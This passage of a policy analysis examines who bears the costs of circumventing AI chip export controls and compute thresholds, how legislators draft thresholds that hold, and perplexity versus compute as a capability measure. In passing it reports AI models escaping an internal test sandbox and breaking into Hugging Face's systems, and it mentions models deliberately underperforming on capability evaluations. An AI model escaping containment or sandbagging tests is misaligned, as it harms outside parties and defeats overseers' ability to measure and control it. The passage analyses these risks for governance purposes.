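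It is much harder to estimate how long the controls have delayed Chinese AI than how many chips they have kept out of China. A developer with less computing power can wait longer for a training run, train a smaller model, or find a more efficient method. As algorithms improve, a shortage may matter less for a given ability a year or two later, though it still makes it harder to train the next, larger model. The chip quantities support the claim that the controls have limited China's computing power, even with heavy smuggling, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the delay in months.

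## Who bears the cost when AI rules are circumvented?

When someone circumvents an export control by smuggling chips, some of the money can be traced because the chips have a price. Circumventing a compute threshold leaves much less evidence. Nobody has identified a developer that shrank a training run to stay below a threshold, and most claims about who bears the cost have to be inferred from the size of the legal duties that a threshold triggers.

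### Restricted buyers and their middlemen

Chinese companies that buy smuggled chips pay more than the manufacturer charges. Epoch AI lists two deals for which it has both prices. In one, a broker resold 4,800 chips, worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price, for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent. In the other, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent.

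In the larger deal, the buyer paid about $47,900 per chip instead of $37,500. The buyer paid the whole $50 million premium, but the middleman did not keep all of it. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the middleman spent $15 million on front companies, freight and staff, and expected to lose another $10 million to seizures. The middleman's profit would be $25 million, and the other $25 million would be a circumvention cost.

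The premium also shows how much enforcement a smuggler can stand. If buyers pay only for chips that arrive, and the middleman has no other expenses, the middleman breaks even when:

share of chips seized = 1 − (purchase price ÷ resale price)

That is 22 percent for the first deal and 51 percent for the second. Seizing one shipment in ten would therefore not have made either deal unprofitable, though the risk of prison might still have deterred people.

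The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate would have cost $11.7 billion from the manufacturer. Premiums like those in the two deals would add very roughly $3 billion to $12 billion over two years. The true figure could easily lie outside that range, because the number of chips is so uncertain and a company that arranges its own smuggling pays no reseller.

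Restricted buyers who obey the law bear a different cost. In the H20 sales, their money bought less than a third of the processing power it would otherwise have bought. How much of either cost restricted buyers pass on to their customers is unknown.

### Chip makers

When chips are smuggled, Nvidia or a server company still makes a sale to the front company at the normal price, and the premium is added later. The measured losses come from the government's efforts to close gaps in the rules.

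Nvidia held a large inventory of H20 chips when the Commerce Department restricted them in April 2025. For the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and parts it no longer expected to use. It also reported $2.5 billion of H20 orders that it couldn't ship that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. The charge was about a tenth of the quarter's $44 billion revenue, and Nvidia's shareholders bore it, at least at first.

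The charge is a fairly good measure of what Nvidia lost on chips it had already made or ordered, but the lost sales are a poorer measure of its losses. Nvidia reused some of the materials and later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Other customers also wanted more AI chips than the industry could make, so factory capacity that would have gone to the H20 could be used for other chips. China's own import limits also kept sales low after Washington allowed them again.

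A company that designs a product to sit just below a limit takes a risk that its competitors don't. The H20 sold well enough before the restriction to justify that risk, but the next such product may be restricted sooner.

### Lawful buyers in other countries

When smugglers route chips through a country, honest buyers there face more checks. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is too recent for anyone to have measured the delays it causes.

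Lost rental income gives some idea of what waiting for a licence costs a data centre's owner. A data centre with room for 1,000 H100s would take in about $1.4 million a month by renting them out at $2 per chip-hour, so each month of waiting costs the owner that much, minus the electricity it saves. Because American-owned companies are exempt, a Malaysian cloud company may have to wait while a nearby American competitor doesn't. The Malaysian company would then lose income and customers because of other people's smuggling.

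Buyers in the Gulf waited six months for US approval to receive advanced chips, partly because of fears that the chips would be diverted to China. President Trump announced agreements to supply the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise shipments to G42 and Humain, the two countries' leading AI companies, until November. It then allowed each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The governments were also negotiating over investment, so fear of diversion does not explain the whole delay.

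Controls on models can also burden lawful foreign users. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national used its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026). The order applied to people by nationality, regardless of why they wanted the models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the episode did lasting damage to America's relations with its allies and its reputation as a supplier, though nobody has quantified that damage.

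### What the duties cost a developer

A developer that complies with rules triggered by a compute threshold pays for duties that a rival below the threshold avoids. Reliable estimates of that cost are hard to find. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. The estimate didn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which were added later. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, complains in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that large developers must file quarterly risk summaries "even when nothing has changed", which it says could turn into box-ticking. It doesn't estimate what the filings cost.

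The cost of a training run is easier to estimate. At the efficiency of Llama 3.1 405B and an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million hours on H100 chips and costs $16 million, and 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much. Newer chips should do the same work for less. The next table compares these costs with two invented budgets for the duties. The small budget would pay for a transparency report and someone to handle incident reports. The large one would pay for 20 specialists at $350,000 each, $2 million of outside evaluation and $1 million of legal work.

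| Yearly cost of duties | Share of a $16 million run (10^25 FLOP) | Share of a $160 million run (10^26 FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 6% | 0.6% |
| $10 million | 62% | 6% |

These shares overstate the burden, because developers also spend heavily on researchers, failed experiments and running the finished model. But the tenfold difference between the columns doesn't depend on the invented budgets. Relative to the cost of the run, a fixed set of duties costs ten times as much for the smallest run above a threshold of 10^25 as for the smallest run above 10^26.

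The extra cost is lower for companies that already did what the rules require. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company has reason to play down the cost of a law it supports, but Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy and long reports on its models. A company like that would mostly be paying for legal work and the effort of meeting deadlines.

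So a rival that stays below the American threshold probably gains only a small cost advantage. Compliant developers may lose more from the political reaction when an uncovered model causes trouble. After the 2026 break-ins, California's review recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, including those whose models had never escaped. Similarly, American banks had to pay for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

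Customers are unlikely to notice the cost of the duties on their bills. If a developer with $500 million of revenue could pass on the full $10 million, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 40 cents. With $20 billion of revenue, the rise would be one cent. Because the cost is fixed, the developer may not be able to pass it on. Customers of a model below the threshold may also lose the transparency report that California would have required. Without one, a hospital or bank choosing between models has to rely on whatever the developer decides to publish.

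### Would a threshold of 10^25 hurt start-ups?

A dispute over a draft federal bill centres on the fear that small companies will bear the cost. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The company then turned the proposals into a draft bill for a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked in October. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, posted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

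Sacks added on 30 November that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He argued that such a low threshold would raise costs for smaller firms and independent developers, and that richer laboratories could absorb those costs more easily (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it meets the compute threshold and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks would have a strong case if compute were the only test, because a well-funded start-up can find $16 million for a training run, and the full duties might cost it more than half that amount again. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calls the draft bill a translation of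 the framework, though the bill's final wording could differ.

Four invented companies show what the second test does. The EU column assumes that each company sells its model in Europe.

| Largest run, yearly AI revenue, yearly AI research spending | Anthropic's framework | California's SB 53 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million, $150 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
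| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million, $400 million | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $300 million, $800 million | Not covered | Covered, lighter duties | Covered |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $2 billion, $1.5 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The first company is the kind of start-up Sacks wants to protect, and the framework exempts it. His objection fits the EU's law better, which has the same compute threshold but no revenue test. For companies the framework covers, duties costing $10 million would amount to at most 2 percent of AI revenue or 1 percent of research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as currently covered.

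Other proposals would reach much smaller companies. A House discussion draft known as GAAIA sets its lower tier at $50 million of revenue for companies that train a frontier model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A Michigan bill described by the Reason Foundation has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At the prices above, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold for its heavier duties at $100 million, but legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly committee analysis.

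Sacks's word "eventually" is better supported. The framework adjusts its revenue limit for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. A company that earns $100 million from AI today and grows by half every year would pass $500 million in four years. By then, 10^25 FLOP will probably cost less than it does now, so the compute test will exclude almost no one who trains a large model. But such a company would no longer be a start-up in the usual sense, and it could afford the duties.

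The framework's scope provisions leave open whether a software company that lightly retrains another developer's model must count the original training compute. If it must, a firm with $500 million of AI revenue could be covered without having paid for a large training run, and there may one day be many such firms. If it counts only its own compute, most Silicon Valley companies will remain outside the framework.

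Four days after Sacks used the figure of 10^27, the announcement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish put most of the company's 2026 models below 10^26. The proposed threshold is less than ten times below those models, rather than the hundred times that Sacks's figure implied.

Anthropic claims that the lower threshold would newly cover more of its models than of most rivals'. This is plausible for Claude, but nobody can check the comparison, and Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' compute totals. All five companies that The Next Web names easily pass the size test or spend enough to pass it, so the revenue and spending limits don't distinguish Anthropic from its main competitors.

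Covering more models would also burden Anthropic less than it might seem. Under the framework, a covered developer's six-monthly risk report addresses every model it offers to outside users, regardless of training compute. A new model needs its own published report only if it is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a dangerous area, or has materially weaker safeguards. Anthropic already publishes such reports, so its claim, even if true, doesn't show that the company would sacrifice much.

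The third company in the table trains a model at twice California's compute threshold but is too small for Anthropic's framework to cover. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the leaked draft would override state laws on frontier AI. If the final bill did that and kept the framework's size limits, this company would have fewer duties than it does today, despite the lower compute threshold. The smaller developer would save on compliance, as Sacks would like, while everyone else would bear the added risk.

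### People who never agreed to the risk

Everyone discussed so far is a party to a sale or investment. They can raise a price, look for another supplier or invest elsewhere, and the incidence formula describes how a cost divides between them. The formula does not cover people who have no dealings with the buyer or the seller.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI chose to run the test and stood to gain from what it learned. Hugging Face had no say in how strong the sandbox should be. Neither it nor the people whose work and accounts were on its site could have charged OpenAI for the risk. After a break-in like this, the victim has to find out what the intruder reached, replace credentials and repair its systems. The cost to Hugging Face is unknown.

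It is also uncertain whether any rule would have prevented the break-in, since SB 53 would at most have required a report afterwards. But the same groups would gain and lose if a developer had deliberately kept a model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer saves the cost of complying, its customers may get a slightly cheaper product, and strangers bear any extra risk.

That extra risk can be small and still outweigh the saving. Duties that cost $10 million a year pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. For a $100 billion accident, a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. Nobody has measured how much reports and audits reduce these chances, so this arithmetic can't show that existing duties are worth their cost. But a developer left to itself would do too little, because it pays the whole $10 million and may bear only a small part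 of the cost of an accident.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on very large accidents. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's rival draft would let a court block a model only if it threatened harm above the same level (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under that provision, a model that seemed likely to cause $300 million of damage to hospitals would stay on sale, and the hospitals would have to absorb the loss or sue.

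Critics also object to how courts would weigh harms under the draft. Hashim reports that a court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The court would still hear about possible victims, because the Commerce Department would have to argue that the model was dangerous, but the draft doesn't list their losses among those the judge must consider, as it does the developer's. Mowshowitz, who is also critical, notes that the department could get a temporary order in an emergency without first notifying the developer.

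### Can liability send the cost back?

A penalty under SB 53 goes to the state and doesn't compensate the people an AI system has harmed. To get compensation, they have to bring a claim under liability law against whoever caused the injury. In the United States, most liability law is state common law, which judges have built up case by case. It has no compute threshold, so a developer can be liable for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as easily as for one trained with 10^27.

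The usual claim would be negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer could have spent $2 million on monitoring that would have cut the chance of a break-in causing $100 million in damage by five percentage points. The expected saving is $5 million, so leaving the monitoring out was negligent. If the break-in happens and the victim wins in court, the developer pays $100 million. A developer that expects this will buy the monitoring whether or not its model is above a compute threshold, so liability can cover cases that a compute rule misses.

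Under Anthropic's framework, complying with a federal regime would not by itself give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. In the response that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino says the draft bill also preserves state common law on liability. But Hashim reports that the draft would prevent state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Victims could then seek damages in state court only after a disaster.

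In practice, victims may never recover much of the cost from the developer. A victim has to know whose model did the damage, which Hugging Face could learn because OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in. The victim also has to prove what the developer did wrong, and the evidence is mostly inside the company. Safety frameworks and incident reports can help because they record what the developer promised and what it knew. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to produce them, so escaping the rule can also make a lawsuit harder to win. American courts are also often reluctant to award damages for negligence when a stranger's loss is purely financial, with no injury or damaged property.

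Even a victim who wins in court can collect only what the developer has. If a company worth $200 million causes $1 billion of damage, its victims recover at most 20% of their losses. The company also has little reason to consider the other $800 million when it decides how careful to be. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap if insurers were willing to cover kinds of accidents that have never happened. Without it, liability is weakest against a small company with a very capable model, the kind that revenue limits exempt.

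## How have rules been drafted so that thresholds hold?

Liability starts only after a model has done harm, and victims often recover little, so much of the protection has to come from how legislators draft the threshold. Legislators have far more practice drafting financial thresholds than compute thresholds, and several times they have rewritten a financial threshold after companies avoided it.

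### Counting every charge

The US Military Lending Act of 2006 capped the cost of credit at 36 percent a year for members of the armed forces and their dependants, and left the Department of Defense to define which loans the cap covered. The department's 2007 rule covered three kinds: payday loans of up to $2,000 for up to 91 days, loans of up to 181 days secured on the borrower's car, and advances on tax refunds.

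Lenders changed their products to avoid the rule. A payday loan for 92 days was exempt, and so was a loan of $2,001 or a credit line that the customer could draw on repeatedly. On $2,000 borrowed for 91 days and repaid at the end, the cap allowed about $180 in charges. A lender charging 300 percent could collect about $1,510 for 92 days, so adding one day to the contract brought in over $1,300 more.

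The department's 2007 rule already counted credit insurance and other add-on products towards the 36 percent cap, but the cap did not apply to loans outside the rule's definition. The 2015 revision extended the cap to most consumer credit, whatever its size or term, and added application and participation fees to the total. It still exempts mortgages, and loans secured on the car or goods they pay for, so disputes now centre on those exemptions. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a car loan stays exempt even if it also pays for an add-on, in that case cover for the gap between the debt and the car's value.

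The evidence of how lenders avoided the 2007 rule is much better than the evidence of what the 2015 rule did for borrowers. Britain's payday-loan cap provides more evidence about borrowers. From January 2015 the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, limited interest and fees to 0.8 percent of the loan per day, default charges to £15, and all charges together to the amount borrowed. A £200 loan therefore costs at most £48 for 30 days. If the borrower doesn't repay, the lender can add £15 and keep charging £1.60 a day until the charges total £200, after about 116 days. A lender gains nothing by calling interest a fee, because the limits cover both, or by rolling the debt into a new loan, because the earlier charges still count.

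The regulator expected about 7 percent of existing borrowers, some 70,000 people, to lose access to payday loans. Its 2017 review estimated that 760,000 borrowers were saving a total of £150 million a year, or about £200 each. It found no evidence that people lenders had turned down were generally worse off, and 63 percent of them thought they were better off.

This result is much better than Chile's, but the regulator was reviewing its own rule, and people without a loan can only guess how they would have fared with one. The cap probably wasn't the only cause, because the regulator had also tightened checks in 2014 on whether borrowers could afford to repay, and lending had already fallen by 35 percent before the cap began.

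Among AI laws, the EU's cumulative total comes closest to an all-in measure, while California's shorter list doesn't mention synthetic data. But compute is harder to add up than the cost of a loan, because one FLOP can add far more ability than another, while a pound of fees costs the borrower the same as a pound of interest. A full count therefore closes gaps but also brings in some models that are weaker than their totals suggest. And as the 2007 rule showed, a complete measure doesn't help if the product is outside the rule anyway. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold of 10^26 even if all its compute is counted.

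### Adding up the parts

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $27,000 could try to avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000, so an aggregation rule requires a bank to add together all the cash transactions that it knows one person made, or had others make, in a single day. The rule doesn't catch a customer who spreads the deposits over three days or three banks. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to split transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally.

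Unlike the aggregation rule, the offence of structuring depends on why someone split the money. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino where he owed $160,000. When the staff told him they would have to report the payment, he went to local banks and bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

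Structuring became easier to prove, and people with nothing to hide had their money seized. Tax investigators could seize a bank account based on the pattern of deposits alone. In 2013 they took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small restaurant in Iowa and kept her deposits small because she thought that saved the bank paperwork. The government eventually returned it. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed a sample of structuring cases and found that about nine in ten involved money from lawful sources. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting these seizures to money from crime and deposits meant to conceal another crime.

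Seferis and Fist (2026) apply the same idea to training in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They use "compute structuring" to mean dividing or disguising a training run to hide its size. The developer might divide the run into successive jobs, spread it across several cloud accounts, or make it look like some other kind of computing.

On paper, existing AI laws deal with the first two. They apply the threshold to the model, not to each job on a cloud provider's machines, so the compute from a run in three stages still counts toward one total. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 makes splitting a run an offence in itself, but a developer that splits one and reports nothing breaks the reporting rule. Splitting matters mostly because it hides the full run from an outsider who sees only one part.

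Seferis and Fist think that cloud providers could probably detect it if fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run, all of them know who their customers are, and they share records of large jobs with each other or a regulator. That sharing is only partly in place. Their goal for detection is also modest. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they count detection as effective if staying unnoticed would take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

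Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a bank deposit. Three deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $27,000, but the parts of a training run have to exchange results constantly or wait for each other. That obstacle may shrink. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that trained models across separate sites with about 500 times less communication than usual, though the models had at most a billion parameters and the experiments used only 32 chips. Developers also pause runs or use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price and breakdowns, so a law that treated every split run as suspicious would repeat the mistake that cost Hinders her savings.

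A developer could also split itself into several companies. SB 53 guards against this in its revenue test by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. The compute test doesn't include affiliates, so two companies with one owner could each do part of the training and argue that neither is a frontier developer. Legislators could close that gap by counting affiliates' compute too.

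### A second trigger and a power to designate

A rule with two tests is easier to escape when the drafters join them with "and" rather than "or". The heavier duties in SB 53 require more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $500 million of revenue, so a company can avoid them by staying under either figure. With "or", it would have to stay under both. Legislators reasonably use "and" to protect small firms, but it also means that threshold drift in one test can defeat the whole rule. If efficient training takes a rich company's models below 10^26 operations, the heavier duties no longer apply to it, whatever its revenue.

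Extra triggers work only for risks that someone foresaw. The Federal Reserve's test for short-term market funding did not catch Silicon Valley Bank, which relied on customer deposits instead. About 94 percent of those deposits were above the insured limit.

A power to designate lets an official add a case that the written tests missed. The Dodd-Frank Act gave this power to a council of American financial regulators, which could place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure might threaten the financial system. The council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital in 2013 and 2014. GE Capital sold most of its business, and the council released it in 2016. MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled its designation the same year, partly because the council had not weighed the costs. The council released AIG in 2017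 and Prudential, the last company on the list, in 2018.

GE Capital's shrinkage is arguably what the law was meant to achieve. But a court defeat and a change of government contributed to the other releases, so a designation power can lapse without being repealed. Designation also gives each target a reason to fight, because it can dispute the regulator's whole judgement, whereas a company above a numerical threshold can dispute only the number.

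The European Commission can designate AI models below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size and data, its benchmark results, and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a new decision after six months. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026, and nobody knows yet how it would fare against a company that fought designation as hard as MetLife did.

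### Who can move the line

The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from the early 1970s. Adjusted for US inflation, it would now be above $75,000. Because Congress never indexed it, the rule gradually spread from very large sums to ordinary ones, such as the price of a used car or a restaurant's weekly takings, and banks came to file about 20 million reports a year. This threshold drift towards covering too much made innocent structuring cases like Hinders's more likely.

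American merger law avoids that problem with automatic indexing. Companies must notify the government of deals above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000 and tied to the size of the economy from 2005. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million without another vote in Congress. Indexing works here because the government publishes the size of the economy, and no company planning a merger can influence it.

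For compute, drafters would first have to choose what to index the threshold to. Erben and colleagues suggest one option, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Another is a threshold that tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. The next table compares the two over two years from an invented starting point, assuming that the largest runs grow 2.5-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by the same factor each year.

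| Threshold | Now | In two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never changed | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Follows a fixed ability | 3 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 |

After two years, the two indexed thresholds differ by a factor of about 39. A regulator that wants to study the newest models should use the higher one, and a regulator worried about a particular danger should use the lower one. Erben and colleagues add two reasons to raise a threshold, which are that society may adapt to a risk and that regulators can examine only a limited number of models. Regulators can't make that choice by formula, and either index would need figures that developers keep secret. Outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's figures were recently shown to be badly wrong.

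Some laws let officials change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do so by delegated act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year, which is often enough to keep up with the technology. But officials still have to act, and the Commission has not taken the study's advice to raise the threshold.

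In California, officials can only recommend changes to the compute threshold. If the Department of Technology recommended a lower one on 1 January 2027, the legislature would normally vote by the autumn, and the new threshold would take effect on 1 January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.5-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 would take about 4 × 10^25 by the end of it. The new threshold would therefore be out of date when it took effect, unless the legislature had allowed for this fall. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027.

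There is a case for California's cautious choice to let only its legislature change the threshold. Moving the threshold changes who has to obey the law, and Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Companies can plan more easily when only a vote can change the figure, and an agency with the power to lower a threshold can also raise it under pressure. But the legislature then has to be willing to decide on the threshold nearly every year.

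### Smaller steps

Another way to make a threshold hold is to give companies less reason to escape it. Pakistan's wage earners stopped bunching below tax thresholds once their tax rose gradually with income, and the Federal Reserve wants smaller steps in its capital surcharge so that banks have less reason to stay just below each one.

Splitting duties across several thresholds leaves fewer runs worth shrinking, as the invented developer from the discussion of notches shows. With $10 million of duties at a single threshold and a $2 million redesign, the developer gained by shrinking runs up to about 5 percent over the threshold. If legislators divide the same duties into four steps of $2.5 million, at thresholds well apart, a redesign saves only $500,000 after its cost at each one, and only runs within about a third of a percent above a threshold are worth shrinking. With steps of $2 million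 or less, the redesign costs at least as much as it saves, so the developer has no reason to shrink a run.

Some duties, such as reporting an incident, can't be divided into smaller portions, and a lower tier that asks only for paperwork may do little for safety. France tried grading duties by time instead. Under a 2019 law, many duties begin only after a firm has stayed above the size threshold for five years in a row. This makes hiring one more worker less risky for a firm that might shrink again, but dropping below the threshold for a single year restarts the count. A five-year delay would also be useless for AI models, because developers replace them within months.

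The AI laws already add some duties in steps. An EU provider that reaches 10^25 FLOP has kept technical documentation since its models passed 10^23, so part of the work is already done. But the extra duties at 10^25 all begin together, which still creates a sudden jump. In California the bigger jump comes at $500 million of revenue. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid it, but one expecting to end the year at $501 million might delay a sale until January.

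### Would a measure of ability hold better?

All of these repairs keep compute as the measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring something closer to ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Then:

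loss = −(average of ln *p* over all the tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss of OpenAI's models falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

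A limit on a model's loss would deal with one cause of threshold drift. A better pre-training algorithm lowers loss even if compute stays the same, so the limit would still apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that a commentator at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made this point in favour of perplexity.

But perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, and much of the recent progress came afterwards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with figures for OpenAI's own models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) sets out these figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

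| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss seems to guarantee a certain level of ability, but a higher loss doesn't rule that ability out. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's published curve that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's loss has fallen quickly since then, so a limit would have more effect now than in 2024.

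In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those built on base models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent of the overall rate. If the same were true at the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would be. Companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else, so the effect could well be smaller.

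Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model trained never to produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the first Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable.

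That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler ones might look like ordinary engineering choices. Developers already differ in how finely they cut text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one developer's software cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other's cuts it into 180, the average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and the second model appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Regulators could solve this particular problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare such a text fairly easily.

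Compute is harder to fake than loss, because a developer may only have to make the number worse to get around a limit on loss. Erben and colleagues listed resistance to circumvention among compute's advantages, since a developer that trains with less compute normally ends up with a weaker model. Anthropic's announcement weakens that argument, but a developer still has to find a better method to get under a compute threshold without losing ability.

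The third objection is that companies would put more into reinforcement learning instead, as Kaplan expects, and that this may carry a greater risk of a model learning to pursue the wrong thing. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning could plausibly turn one of today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that developers under a limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so progress could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it.

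Even so, Larsen and colleagues would welcome the limit as a first standard that developers could amend, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants monitoring and AI's share of the development work to get as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

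A capability score for the finished model would have ranked GPT-4o, o1 and o3 correctly, and a threshold based on it would still cover capable models when training them takes less compute. But the score is available only after training, and it could be too low because the model deliberately underperformed or because its developer left a skill out of the tested version and restored it later. A company that knows which benchmarks count also has a strong incentive to find out what keeps the score down.

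Pachocki's limits would stop development until the industry reached a milestone, so companies would have a much stronger incentive to game them than if the same measures only triggered duties. The EU could use such measures to trigger duties without new legislation. It would keep compute as the early test and treat a high capability score as grounds for designating a model that used less compute.

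## Who has to do the checking for a threshold to hold?

Someone has to supply the figure for a threshold, whether it measures compute or ability. Under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, that is usually the developer, which also bears the burden if the figure is high. Tax authorities have the same problem with people who declare their own income, and economists have measured how much difference it makes when someone else reports it too.

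### What Danish tax auditors found

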